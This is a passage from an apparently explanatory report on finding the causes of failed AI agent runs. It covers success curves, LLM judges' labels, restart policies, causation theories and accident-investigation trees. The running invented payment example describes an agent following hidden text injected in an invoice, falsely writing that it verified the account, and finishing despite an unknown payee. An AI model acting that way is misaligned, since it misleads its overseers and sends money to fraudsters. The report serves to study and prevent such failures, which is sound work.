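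Shen and colleagues define the point of no return as the earliest step after which V stays at or below 0.15, with 95% confidence at each tested step. This is weaker than Chen and colleagues' requirement that every feasible continuation fail, but it can be tested. In the payment run, V falls below 0.15 at step 10. But Shen and colleagues' procedure needs 24 continuations without a success to confirm the point, and an agent with a 5% chance of success would fail 24 times in a row only 29% of the time. A real measurement would therefore often put the point of no return at step 17.

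The payment tool, which never checks accounts, is assigned no share of the failure. A constant fault like this lowers the starting chance of success but is present throughout, so it does not appear as a drop at any step. If a tool that checked accounts would raise the agent's success rate from 80% to 98%, replacing the tool could be the best repair available, yet the shares of the agent's steps would still add up to 100%. Finding such a fault requires comparing the starting success rate with and without it.

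The hidden text was also in the invoice from the start, so the starting value already includes part of its effect. The drop at step 9 reflects only that the agent followed the text this time. If a tool fails at random, the step where it fails can get a large share of the blame, even if the agent's action was sensible.

### How the curves were measured

The main agent in the experiment was Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, with a simple harness and a limit of 100 steps. It attempted 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, eight times each. It solved 77 tasks on every attempt and 28 on none. Shen and colleagues took their failed runs from the 21 tasks it had solved two to six times, because a step can't lower the chance of success on a task the agent never solves. Their results therefore cover tasks of moderate difficulty for this agent.

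To continue a run from the middle, they first had to restore the files and programs to their state at that step. They re-executed the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment and, after every command, compared the output and the changed files with the record. They discarded a run at the first mismatch. This excluded about a quarter of the runs they tried, usually because a command had printed something unpredictable, such as a random token. That left 47 failed runs by the main agent and, in a repeat of the experiment, 60 by the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

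They sampled each curve in stages:

1. They continued the run eight times from every fifth step up to step 50, and from every tenth step after that.
2. Where the success rate fell by at least 0.25 between two of these points, they tested steps in between to narrow down the drop.
3. They raised the number of continuations to 32 on both sides of the largest drop they had found.
4. They looked for the point of no return.
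5. They tested the chance of success just before and just after each step that a judge had named.

A curve took 331 continuations on average, including 55 for the judges' steps.

Of the 47 failures, 30 were erosion and 17 were cliffs. For the smaller agent, 40 of 60 failures were erosion. When Shen and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated curves of known shape, it misclassified about a fifth of one type of cliff as erosion but almost never misclassified erosion as a cliff, so the true share of erosion may be somewhat lower than measured.

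One cliff came from a task about incorrect spacing between parts of a figure in Matplotlib, a plotting library. At step 5, the agent read the code for the relevant class, and 9 of 32 continuations from there succeeded. At step 6, it decided that a different class must handle the spacing and ran a harmless search for it, and none of the 32 continuations from there succeeded. In an erosion case from SymPy, a mathematics library, the agent's chance of success dwindled over about twenty steps while it pursued a mistaken idea about one function.

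The largest drop tended to come early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit to the code. The point of no return followed a median of six steps later.

These medians make the location of the largest drop look much more certain than it is. When Shen and colleagues simulated their full schedule on the fitted curves, it found the exact step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. Even for cliffs, it found the exact step in only 39% of simulations. With 32 continuations on each side, the estimate of a real drop of 0.3 still has a sizeable sampling error, and an erosion curve has several drops of similar size.

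The step limit also affects the curves. The main agent ran out of steps in 31% of its continuations, so some late drops may mean only that it had too few steps left to finish. Shen and colleagues repeated the first stage for ten runs with all 100 steps available from every starting point. The largest drop stayed within three steps of its original position in six runs and moved later in the other four. The smaller agent ran out of steps in 58% of its continuations, so its curves are weaker evidence of where it made mistakes.

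### Testing judges' labels against the curves

Four OpenAI models judged the 47 failed runs, using the instructions Rahman and colleagues wrote for finding the first mistake in a software run. The judges named a step 162 times and answered "no mistake" 26 times.

Only 7 of these 188 answers named the step with the largest drop, which Shen and colleagues call the decisive step. Where they could not isolate one step, any step in the short interval containing the drop counted. Another 67 answers named an earlier step, 45 named a later step that was not past the point of no return, and 43 named a step past it. Even a perfect judge would often miss the measured step, because the measurement is often wrong. But if the simulations are a fair guide, a perfect judge would match it about 28% of the time, while these judges matched it 4% of the time.

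Each label can also be tested directly, without finding the largest drop, by checking whether the agent's measured success rate fell at that step. It did not fall at 107 of the 162 labelled steps (66%). Some of these labels came so late that the agent already had no chance of success. But the published totals imply that the rate also did not fall at 44 of the 74 labels that did not come after the largest drop.

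The estimate of whether the success rate fell at a step uses at least 16 continuations on each side of the step. A real fall from 50% to 40% would go unnoticed about a third of the time, and one from 50% to 20% only about 5% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that most labelled steps did not greatly lower the chance of success, but weaker evidence that they did not lower it at all. For the smaller agent, the rate did not fall at 63% of labels, and 14 of 240 answers named the decisive step.

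The labels were still better than random guesses. On average, the steps named by the newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, accounted for 16% of the total loss when counted with one step on either side. A randomly chosen step accounted for 4%, and OpenAI o3's labels accounted for 5%.

The newest judges also each flagged a mistake in eight of ten successful runs, compared with four for GPT-5.5 and three for o3. With the smaller agent, they flagged all ten successful runs. The right answer for these runs was "no mistake", because the judges were told to look for an error that had contributed to a wrong outcome or prevented a correct solution. This holds even if the agent made a real mistake and later repaired it, as Rahman and colleagues often found in software work.

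More careful labelling reduced false alarms but did not bring the labels much closer to the drops in success rate. A human annotator who did not know which runs had failed flagged one of the ten successful runs, and Claude Opus 5.5, working from the same pages, flagged none. But when Shen and colleagues tested 10 of the human's labels and 12 of Claude's, the success rate did not fall at 5 of the human's or 9 of Claude's. Because there was only one human annotator, it is unclear how much another person's labels would have differed.

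### Using the curves to decide when to restart

An operator may want to abandon a failing run and restart the task with the remaining steps when a fresh attempt has a better chance of success than continuing. Shen and colleagues define the restart point as the first step where this advantage is at least 0.10. They also estimated what different policies would achieve on their sample of tasks.

| When the agent starts again | Expected success on runs that failed | Expected success on all runs |
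|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.44 |
| At the measured restart point | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| At the point of no return | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| At GPT-6.1 Sol's label | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| At OpenAI o3's label | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Always at step 10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Restarting at the measured point raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at the point a judge labeled lowered it for all four judges, by 0.03 to 0.08.

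However, the comparison is biased towards the measured point. On the failed runs alone, GPT-6.1 Sol's labels did slightly better than the restart point, and their overall loss came from restarting runs that would have succeeded. Shen and colleagues had no curves for successful runs, so they assumed that a policy based on the curves would never restart one. That is unrealistic, particularly because the restart point was at step 0 in 13 of the 30 runs that had one, before the agent had done anything that could distinguish a failing run from a successful one.

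They also tried real restarts, making eight fresh attempts for each of those 30 runs. These attempts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. In the per-run results, the whole gain came from the 17 runs with a later restart point, where fresh attempts succeeded 49% of the time and continuing about 25%. For the 13 runs with a restart point at step 0, the figures were 26% and 27%. Restarting before the first step is the same as continuing, so any difference there is sampling error.

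No operator would measure a full curve to make this decision, because one of the hundreds of continuations it requires would probably solve the task. A practical system has to predict failure from the record so far. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor to do this in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* and tested it with the same benchmark, harness and main model. They set it to catch many failures, which meant it also stopped about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded.

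Restarting from scratch after each alarm raised the success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%. The paper's figures imply that these restarts turned about 4.6% of all runs from failure to success and about 4.4% from success to failure. Giving the new attempt the code edits from the abandoned run, which it could inspect, apply or ignore, raised the success rate to 71.8%. This was partly because only 8.8% of the wrongly stopped runs now failed, compared with 27.5% before. The method used 44% more tokens than running each task once.

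A fresh start can also discard finished work. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes an agent that had to repair an astronomy library and catalogue some test files without changing them. It repaired the library, then ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting and overwrote six of the files. Restarting recovered the files but lost the repairs. In a case like this, it makes more sense to return to the point just before the damage and tell the agent what the setting had done.

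### Whether labels and curves measure the same thing

A first-mistake label marks a step that was wrong given the evidence at the time, while a drop marks a step after which this particular agent was less likely to succeed. These can be different steps, because an agent can make a mistake that it easily repairs, or take a reasonable action that happens to lead it to a wrong idea.

Rahman and colleagues require an error to be a decision that changes something, which can include a wrong thought but not a passive reading of the environment. This makes some disagreement inevitable. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, 81% of decisive steps were reads and only 6% were edits, yet the judges put 31% of their labels on edits. In the Matplotlib run, three judges chose step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full. Their choice is defensible given the question they were asked, although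 the agent's chance of success had collapsed eleven steps earlier.

The argument for curves is that they are based on outcomes rather than on a judge's reading of the record. The judges often disagreed. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-5.5 and o3 gave the same answer for only 3 of 57 runs, including the successful ones. A benchmark that uses such labels as its reference can also give the wrong method the top score. GPT-6 Luna, a small model that Shen and colleagues tested for comparison, agreed best with the other judges' labels, but its own labels covered the fourth-largest share of the loss among the automated judges and simple rules. For an operator deciding whether to stop a run, the agent's actual chance of success is more relevant than a judge's label.

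The argument for labels is that an action can be wrong even if it does not change the result. Labarta, Pahde and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity*, tested this with agents repairing a small simulated computer network. They could calculate exactly how many faults remained after each command, and so tell whether it had repaired or broken something. A chess engine similarly scores a move against the best one available, regardless of who is playing.

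They then estimated the agent's chance of success before and after 102 such commands by one model, Qwen3-14B, by running four continuations from each state. Nineteen of the commands had broken something, but the estimate did not change for any of them. In 85 of the 102 cases, no continuation had succeeded before the command. Four continuations are too few to detect small changes, but running more would not solve the main problem, which is that an agent already certain to fail can do further damage without lowering its chance of success. The estimate changed in 27 cases and moved in the right direction in 26 of them.

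The curves also barely show errors that an agent makes every time. The best judge that Canale and Soulis tested chose steps where the agent's action almost always led to failure, while the judge's replacement led to success more than half the time. If the agent would almost always have chosen the same action at such a step, V would barely drop there, even though a different action would usually have saved the run. A developer would want to know about that step because the agent keeps making the same mistake.

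Researchers working on mathematical reasoning met the same problem earlier. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained models to find the first wrong step in a solution, using labels from different sources. They scored the models with F1, which here combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones. The average F1 was 40.1 with labels based on whether continuations reached the right answer, 46.5 with a language model's judgements and 56.5 with human labels. The test was to find the first incorrect step, so it favoured labels that mark whether each step is correct.

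Sampling more continuations may not make the resulting labels match human ones. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that the two differ no matter how capable the model is or how many continuations it produces. One reason, as *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) points out, is that a model can correct a flawed step later and still get the right answer.

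Labels and curves therefore measure different things, and a mismatch between them does not by itself show that the label is wrong. If a label falls where the curve is flat, an investigator can read the continuations from just before that step to find out why. If the agent repeats the error in nearly all of them, the developer should probably correct it even though the step's share of the drop is close to zero. If the agent makes the error and then repairs it, the cause of the failure is elsewhere. If the continuations fail for some other reason, the run was probably beyond recovery before the labelled step, and the investigator should look earlier in the record.

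## Dividing a failure among causes that interact

In the controlled test of the invented payment, removing the hidden text prevented most failures, and so did adding the register check. If each repair gets credit for every failure it prevented, the total credit exceeds the number of failures. But with other combinations of errors, no single repair helps, so no error looks like a cause.

### Where the but-for test breaks

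Under the usual test in law and philosophy, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The concept of a decisive error is a version of this test. The test works well when a failure has one cause, but it can give the wrong answer when there are several.

The but-for test finds no cause when a failure is overdetermined. Suppose a coding agent mishandles leap years at step 12 and, at step 30, deletes a file the program needs. Either error is enough to make the tests fail, so correcting only one would not prevent the failure.

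In pre-emption, one error causes the failure before another can. Suppose that at step 5, an agent tidying a server mistakenly schedules a script to delete the customer database at midnight. At step 20, at 11 p.m., the agent mistypes a command and deletes the database. The mistyped command plainly did the damage, but neither error passes the but-for test, because either error alone would have deleted the database by midnight.

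Two causes are joint when each is necessary for the failure but neither is sufficient. In the payment run, the hidden text and the missing register check were joint causes, because each was harmless without the other. The but-for test correctly identifies both, but it makes each seem responsible for the whole loss. *Causal Agent Replay* points out that the separate effects of two such steps can add up to about twice the total effect.

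One remedy is to describe the outcome in more detail. For example, the mistyped command was necessary for the database to disappear at 11 p.m. rather than midnight. The legal scholars Wright and Puppe (2016) object in their survey *Causation* that this method could make anything a cause. If the description of an injury mentions the victim's hat, wearing the hat becomes necessary for that injury.

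### Causes as parts of a sufficient set

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, starts with a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned stove could have started one. Nor was it sufficient, since the fire also needed flammable material and the absence of a sprinkler. Mackie calls it an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In symbols, the outcome happens exactly when

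$$(A \text{ and } X) \text{ or } Y$$

where A is the short circuit, X the other conditions it needed, and Y all the other ways a fire could start. In the payment run, A could be the hidden text, X the missing check and a payment tool that accepts any account, and Y every other route to a misdirected payment.

For Mackie, saying that A caused an outcome usually implies that A was present, that the other conditions A needed to produce the outcome were present, and that no other sufficient set of conditions was. In a case of overdetermination, such as lightning and a cigarette igniting the same straw at the same moment, neither meets this requirement because the other was also sufficient. Mackie accepts this result, arguing that people are unsure how to use the word "cause" in such cases.

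Mackie also observes that what counts as a cause depends on the comparison being made, which he calls the causal field. If we ask why one payment run failed when others succeeded, the payment tool is part of the background, because it was the same in every run. But the tool becomes a possible cause if we ask why this company loses more money than its competitors.

*Causation in Tort Law* (Wright, 1985) developed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome and would not have been sufficient without it. Unlike Mackie's account, the test allows several such sets at once. The leap-year error is necessary to one sufficient set and the deleted file to another, so both are causes of the failed tests.

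The test handles pre-emption by requiring every member of the set to be present. For the script to delete the database at midnight, the database still had to exist. It was already gone by then, so scheduling the script did not cause the loss. Wright and Puppe give the example of someone who drinks a lethal poison but is beheaded before it takes effect.

Small contributions are harder to classify, and Wright and Puppe disagree about whether they count as causes. Suppose a run fails if the agent wastes at least 20 minutes in total, and one error wastes 20 minutes while another wastes 10. Wright would count the smaller error as a cause, because if the larger one is described only as wasting "at least 10 minutes", the smaller one is needed to complete a set of conditions sufficient for failure. Puppe would not, because the larger error was enough by itself.

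### Changing other events to test for a cause

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, define causes using a model with a variable for each event and equations for how the events affect one another. In plain terms, their test for a cause has three parts:

1. The suspected cause and the outcome both happened.
2. After changing some other events if necessary, the investigator can prevent the outcome by changing the suspected cause. With the suspected cause left as it was, the outcome must still happen under those changes, even if any of the remaining events are set back to what they were in reality.
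3. The suspected cause contains nothing superfluous.

The investigator tests the mistyped command at step 20 by imagining that nobody scheduled the script. In that case, the database is lost only if the command runs, so the command is a cause.

To test whether the script was a cause, the investigator imagines that the agent never typed the command. Whether the database survives then depends on the script. But in reality the script deleted nothing, because the database was already gone. If the investigator restores that fact while still imagining that the command was never typed, the database survives even though the agent scheduled the script. The script therefore fails the second part of the test.

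Halpern later simplified the definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), which lets the investigator hold other events fixed only at their actual values. Holding fixed the fact that the script deleted nothing is enough to show that the command caused the loss. For the coding agent, the cause is now the two errors together, and each error is part of that cause.

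Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the original definition into a number. Let k be the smallest number of other events that must change before the outcome depends on the suspected cause. The degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

and it is zero for anything that is not a cause. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, every vote for the winner is already decisive and has a degree of 1.

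| Case | But-for test | Mackie | NESS | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leap-year error and deleted file | Neither | Not covered | Both | 1/2 each |
| Mistyped command and scheduled script | Neither | Command | Command | Command 1/2, script 0 |
| Hidden text and missing check | Both | Both | Both | 1 each |

These degrees can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of the failure. They total 2 for the joint causes of the misdirected payment and 6 for the six decisive votes in a 6–5 election.

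Chockler and Halpern define blame as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to have, given what they knew. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which, the person holding it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. For assessing an agent's decision, blame is closer than responsibility to the planning test, which also ignores what became known later.

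### Objections to these accounts

Halpern and Pearl acknowledge that two closely related models can give different answers. If the model of the server has no variable for whether the scheduled script deleted anything, the script passes their test and counts as a second cause of the loss. Anyone using the test therefore also needs to justify the choice of variables. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) responds that judgments about actual causes can be partly subjective without causation itself being completely subjective.

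An analyst must also choose which omissions to count as causes. The payment would not have gone wrong if the finance director had telephoned the supplier, but few people would list that missing call as a cause. Excluding it while including the missing register check requires a standard for what normally happens or ought to happen. Chockler and Halpern discuss a version of the definition that permits only reasonable changes to other events, but someone still has to decide which changes are reasonable.

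The degree of responsibility also does not reflect the size of a contribution. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), one voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls one. If the first voter can split their votes evenly, that single change makes the second voter decisive, so the second voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

Wright and Puppe object more generally to asking what would have happened otherwise, because the answer depends on which alternative one imagines. If a driver had not been speeding, they might have driven at the limit or been playing golf. Rerunning an agent lets an investigator observe what follows a correction, but the answer still depends on which correction they choose.

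### Shares and savings

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, divides a total among contributors. For failures, one imagines adding the causes one at a time, records how much each raises the failure rate when it is added, and averages over every possible order. If N is the set of causes and v(S) is the failure rate when only the causes in S are present, the share of cause i is

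$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the causes in S come before i.

Suppose the company tests a new version of its payment agent with and without hidden text in the invoice, and with and without a register check in the plan. These failure rates are invented.

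| | Check in the plan | Check missing |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden text | 2% | 5% |
| Hidden text | 10% | 70% |

Adding the injection first raises the failure rate from 2% to 10%, or 8 points. Adding it after the missing check raises the rate from 5% to 70%, or 65 points. The injection's share is the average of the two, 36.5 points. The missing check adds 3 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its share is 31.5 points. The two shares add up to the full rise of 68 points.

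Most of that rise comes from the combination. The injection alone adds 8 points and the missing check alone adds 3, which leaves an interaction of

$$70 - 10 - 5 + 2 = 57 \text{ points}$$

The Shapley value splits this interaction equally between the two causes. The equal split is a convention for dividing credit fairly, and the experiment provides no evidence that either cause produced half of the interaction. Adding the causes only in the order they occurred, which is in effect how a success curve assigns shares, would give 3 points to the missing check and 65 to the injection.

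The shares also don't measure how much a repair would lower the failure rate. With both causes present, the rate is 70%. Removing only the hidden text lowers it to 5%, and adding only the check lowers it to 10%. Either repair prevents most failures, although each cause's share is only about half of the total.

The two savings add up to 125 points, more than the 68 available, because both include the 57-point interaction. Once the company has made one repair, the other saves little. If it removes the text first, adding the check saves another 3 points. If it adds the check first, removing the text saves another 8.

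With overdetermination, repairing one error instead lowers the failure rate by less than that error's share. If either of two errors alone raised the failure rate from 2% to 70%, and both together also gave 70%, each would have a share of 34 points. Repairing only one would leave the rate at 70%, while repairing both would lower it by 68 points.

How many failures a fix prevents in ordinary use also depends on how common each cause is. If the check were always missing but only one invoice in 1,000 contained hidden text, removing the text would lower the overall failure rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. Adding the check would lower it by about 3 percentage points, because the check also catches ordinary mistakes. The company might still remove the hidden text first if fraud costs much more per failure than ordinary mistakes do.

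### Testing for an interaction

The table of failure rates comes from a factorial experiment, in which the company tests every combination of the causes. If the company only removed one cause at a time from the failed run, it would find the 65-point and 60-point reductions in the failure rate but not the 2% rate with neither cause, which it needs to calculate the interaction.

With 50 runs in each of the four conditions, the 95% interval for the interaction would run from roughly 40 to 74 points, which is clear evidence that the causes work together. But the same experiment could not show which cause has the larger share. With two causes, the difference between their shares equals the difference between their separate effects. That difference is 5 points here, and its 95% interval would run from about −5 to 15.

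Each extra cause doubles the number of conditions, so ten causes would need 1,024. Some combinations may also make no sense. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn against correcting an error in the history an agent sees while leaving the damage from that error in its environment. For example, the agent could read that it never issued a refund but find the refund in the database, which would not happen in a real run.

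*Causal Agent Replay* avoids testing every combination of steps by sampling the orders in which they are added. In an artificial model where the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, it assigned those steps 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step almost nothing. The three values summed to 0.909, close to the correct total of 0.91. This is a useful check of the calculation, but it doesn't show how well the method performs on real agents.

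### Planted faults in a payment system

*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) tested several methods on a problem similar to the payment example. An automated policy uses messages from four simulated financial systems to handle orders whose payments may still be unsettled. Messages can arrive late, twice, in the wrong order or not at all. Sharma planted known causes in 545 episodes: 169 with one faulty message, 126 with two that did harm only together, 70 with two that were each enough to cause the failure, and 180 where the policy was at fault. The episodes also contained harmless faults as distractors.

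| What the method changes | One fault | Joint faults | Either fault sufficient | Replays per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's actions only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 70.5 |
| One message at a time | 100% | 100% | 0% | 8.4 |
| The smallest set of messages that removes the loss | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.3 |
| Combinations of messages, for Shapley values | 100% | 100% | 100% | 280.1 |

The percentages are the share of episodes in which the method ranked a true cause first. The zeros in the first row follow from the method's design, because it had no variable for a message and could attribute failures only to the policy. In the experiment, this omission led the method to attribute $114,383.40 of losses from faulty messages to the policy's decisions.

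In one episode, the policy lost $28 on an order because one message was missing and others arrived out of sequence. The Shapley value assigned $14 to each fault, but fixing either one would have saved the whole $28. The method that considers only actions assigned all $28 to the policy's failure to ship the goods at the start, before it had any evidence of payment.

Such interactions were common in a separate sample of 320 episodes without planted causes. In 27.8% of the episodes, the savings from repairing messages one at a time did not add up to the total effect of the faulty messages. In 5.6%, no single repair saved anything, although repairing all the messages would have changed the loss. Faults could also reduce losses, so a cause's share can be negative. One policy that shipped goods too readily lost slightly less money with faulty messages than without them.

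Sharma's policies were fixed programs, not language models, so one replay gave an exact answer. A language-model agent would need each replay run many times. At 50 runs per replay, finding the smallest set would take about 115 runs per failure, and calculating the Shapley values would take about 14,000. The frequencies depend on how the benchmark generates faults, so they do not estimate how often causes interact in real payment systems.

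### Joint causes in teams of language models

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) applied the modified Halpern–Pearl definition to a team of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems. A planner assigned work to three solvers, an aggregator combined their answers, and a verifier checked the result. Du and Chen inserted faults and replayed runs to establish which agents had contributed to each wrong answer.

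In 138 of 145 failures, both a solver and the aggregator were causes. The paper gives a range of 95–98% across three batches, but its counts for one batch come to 91%. The aggregator had a declared duty to combine the answers correctly, and doing so would usually have prevented the failure. A label naming only the solver would have left out a cause in nearly every case.

Du and Chen measured each method's error as the total difference between the degrees of responsibility it assigned and the reference degrees. The error was 0.589 for a language-model judge, 0.223 for Shapley values and 0.159 for their own method. Their method had an advantage because the reference used the same concepts of duty and responsibility. With the smallest model they tested, Shapley values were more accurate, with an error of 0.041 compared with 0.111 for their method.

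When Du and Chen changed the standard of conduct but kept the causal facts the same, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. An investigator who reports that an agent was at fault should therefore state which duty it broke.

### When one label is enough

Naming a single root cause is defensible if repairing that cause alone would prevent most of the failures and no other single repair would. To test this, the investigator should repair one cause at a time, leaving the other conditions as they were in the failed run, and compare the causes that someone could realistically change. A single entry is also reasonable on a form that only records which repair the company chose, but the entry should be called a repair rather than the root cause.

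Other cases need several labels and a note of how the causes combine. If either of two repairs alone would prevent the failure, as in the misdirected payment, the report should list both causes as joint. If only making both repairs would prevent it, the report should list the causes as separately sufficient, so that nobody closes the case after the first repair. The report should list a pre-empted error, such as the scheduled script, as a hazard that still needs correcting, but not as a cause of this failure.

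Sometimes no single step stands out as the cause. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions, and concludes that such harm can be attributed only to the participating agents as a group. The form should allow both that answer and "no cause established". In Du and Chen's simulated accidents with no culprit, language-model judges always named one, even when the prompt offered "NONE" as an option.

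## Drawing a causal tree and using other accident-investigation methods

Accident investigators have long recorded several causes for one event, including conditions that existed before anyone made a mistake. INRS's *L'analyse de l'accident du travail* explains one of their simpler tools, the causal tree (*arbre des causes*), a diagram of the facts that led to an accident. INRS, a French institute for workplace safety, has promoted the method since the 1970s. The method assumes that a workplace accident never has a single cause.

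### How to build the tree

Investigators first collect facts about the people involved, what they were doing, their equipment and their surroundings. A fact must be something one could observe or check. "He was driving too fast" is a judgement, and the fact behind it might be that he was driving at 30 km/h.

INRS also excludes "negative facts", such as the absence of a guard rail, because they describe a missing remedy rather than a cause. The investigator would instead write that the man was working at the edge of a drop. People who write that a guard rail was missing will probably propose adding one and may never ask whether anyone needed to work there.

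Investigators next separate states, which were true on any ordinary day, from variations, which were departures from the usual. According to Andéol-Aussage's *L'arbre des causes*, the search for variations guides the method. States still belong in the tree, since the accident could not have happened without them.

The investigator then starts from the harm and works backward, asking two questions about each fact. What was necessary for it to happen? Was that enough, or did it take something else as well? The answers give three kinds of link:

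- In a chain, one earlier fact was enough.
- In a conjunction, two or more independent facts were necessary together.
- In a disjunction, one earlier fact led to two or more independent facts. Despite the name, this means "and" rather than "or", so "branch" is a clearer word.

One of INRS's teaching cases contains all three kinds of link. A quarry mechanic lost a leg because the drum of a conveyor belt caught it, which is a chain. The drum caught his leg because he fell on the drum, it was turning and it was within reach, which is a conjunction. Earlier, stones had blocked a hopper. The blockage forms a branch because it led him both to go straight into the tunnel that housed the hopper and to try to free the stones by hand with a metal rod.

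### The tree for the misdirected payment

Three conditions in the invented payment case lie outside the trajectory, and people would naturally describe all of them as something missing. Under INRS's rule, they need rewording:

- "The tool has no payee check" becomes "the tool sends money to any valid account number".
- "Nobody treated invoices as untrusted" becomes "the harness gives the model invoice text in the same form as the company's instructions".
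- "No rule required a lookup" becomes "the company's instructions leave the choice of checks to the agent".

The table shows the whole tree, starting with the harm. INRS draws a dotted line where how a fact came about is uncertain, and the table marks similar doubts in words.

| Fact | What was necessary for it | Link |
|---|---|---|
| The company loses the money. | The tool sends the money to the false account (step 17). The agent finishes the task after receiving a confirmation that names an unknown payee (steps 19 to 22). | Conjunction; the second part is uncertain |
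| The tool sends the money to the false account. | The agent submits a payment to that account (step 17). The tool sends money to any valid account number (state). | Conjunction |
| The agent receives a confirmation that names an unknown payee. | The tool sends the money to the false account. | Branch, because the same fact also leads directly to the loss |
| The agent submits a payment to the false account. | It copies the account from hidden text (step 9). Its plan goes straight from the invoice to the payment (step 3). It writes that it has verified the account (step 10). | Conjunction; the third part is uncertain |
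| The agent copies the false account. | The invoice contains hidden text giving that account. The harness gives the model invoice text in the same form as the company's instructions (state). | Conjunction |
| The invoice contains hidden text. | An unknown person put it there. | Chain |
| The plan goes straight from the invoice to the payment. | The company's instructions leave the choice of checks to the agent (state). | Incomplete |

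The agent's conduct at step 19 mattered only if the bank could still have recalled the money. The claim at step 10 is an uncertain cause of the payment because the agent might have paid without writing it. The last row is incomplete because the same agent sometimes plans a lookup under the same instructions, and nothing in the record explains why it didn't this time.

A form with the single entry "injection, step 9" would record only one of these facts, and the company would probably filter its invoices and leave the payment tool unchanged. With the tree, a group from different departments can look for ways to remove each fact before management chooses which to use.

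INRS suggests criteria for that choice, including whether a measure will last, whether it adds work that people will be tempted to skip, whether it applies elsewhere and whether it moves the risk somewhere else. A reminder in the agent's prompt is quick to add, but the model may ignore it. A payment tool that compares accounts with the vendor register would last longer and also catch misprints, but it could move the risk to the register, because a fraudster would then have a reason to tamper with it.

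INRS says that every fact in a finished tree was necessary for the accident, so removing any one of them would have prevented it. Every fact in the tree therefore passes a but-for test, which means the tree cannot represent an overdetermined failure, in which no single error was necessary. For such a failure, the investigator has to draw a separate tree for each error or use a method that can join causes with "or".

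### What other methods would add

"Five whys" is the simplest alternative. The investigator asks why the harm happened, then why that cause happened, and so on until about the fifth answer, which is treated as the root cause. Card (2016), in *The problem with '5 whys'*, tried it on a hospital error in which a patient received someone else's medicine. One line of questions ended at the poor design of a wristband printer, and an equally reasonable one ended at a workplace culture of just getting the job done. A causal tree of the same incident had 30 pathways and more than 75 causes and contributing factors, of which five whys would identify one or two.

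Card also disputes the assumption that the most distant cause is the best one to repair. If nurses could not give a medicine without scanning the wristband, most of the earlier causes would no longer matter for this kind of error. For the payment, the equivalent repair is a check in the tool at step 17.

A fault tree has "or" links as well as "and" links, and engineers often draw one before anything has gone wrong. As Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Cause tree* explains, a complete fault tree would contain every possible route to an accident, so the causal tree of a real accident would be part of it. A complete fault tree for the payment would include routes that this run did not take, such as a corrupted vendor register.

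The remaining methods give more attention to organisations. HFACS (Human Factors Analysis and Classification System) comes from aviation. Its 19 categories cover unsafe acts, the preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. AcciMap, which the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen developed in the 1990s, maps causes at several levels, from government and regulators down to equipment. CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats an accident as a failure of control. The investigator lists everyone and everything that should have kept the system safe, and asks what each was responsible for and why its actions seemed reasonable at the time.

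| Method | Starting point | What it can represent | What it would add for the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five whys | The harm | One line of causes | A quick first account that omits most of the tree |
| Causal tree | The harm | Facts that were jointly necessary for one event | The link between the agent's steps and the conditions around them |
| Fault tree | An outcome to avoid | Alternative routes to that outcome | Other ways to pay the wrong account |
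| HFACS | Causes that someone has already identified | Categories on four levels | Counts that the company can compare across many failures |
| AcciMap | The harm and the organisations around it | Influences between levels | The parts played by the bank, the tool's vendor and regulators |
| CAST | The controls that should have prevented the harm | Gaps in responsibility, mistaken beliefs and poor feedback | Whether anyone thought that checking accounts was their job |

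CAST seems the best fit for the tool's missing check. The finance department might have assumed that the tool compared accounts with the register, while the vendor might have assumed that customers did so before paying. Neither assumption would appear in the agent's record.

A causal tree is probably enough for one ordinary failed run, and a developer could draw the tree in an afternoon. AcciMap and CAST require people to study the surrounding organisations, which makes sense only after serious harm or a long series of similar failures.

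### Where the search stops

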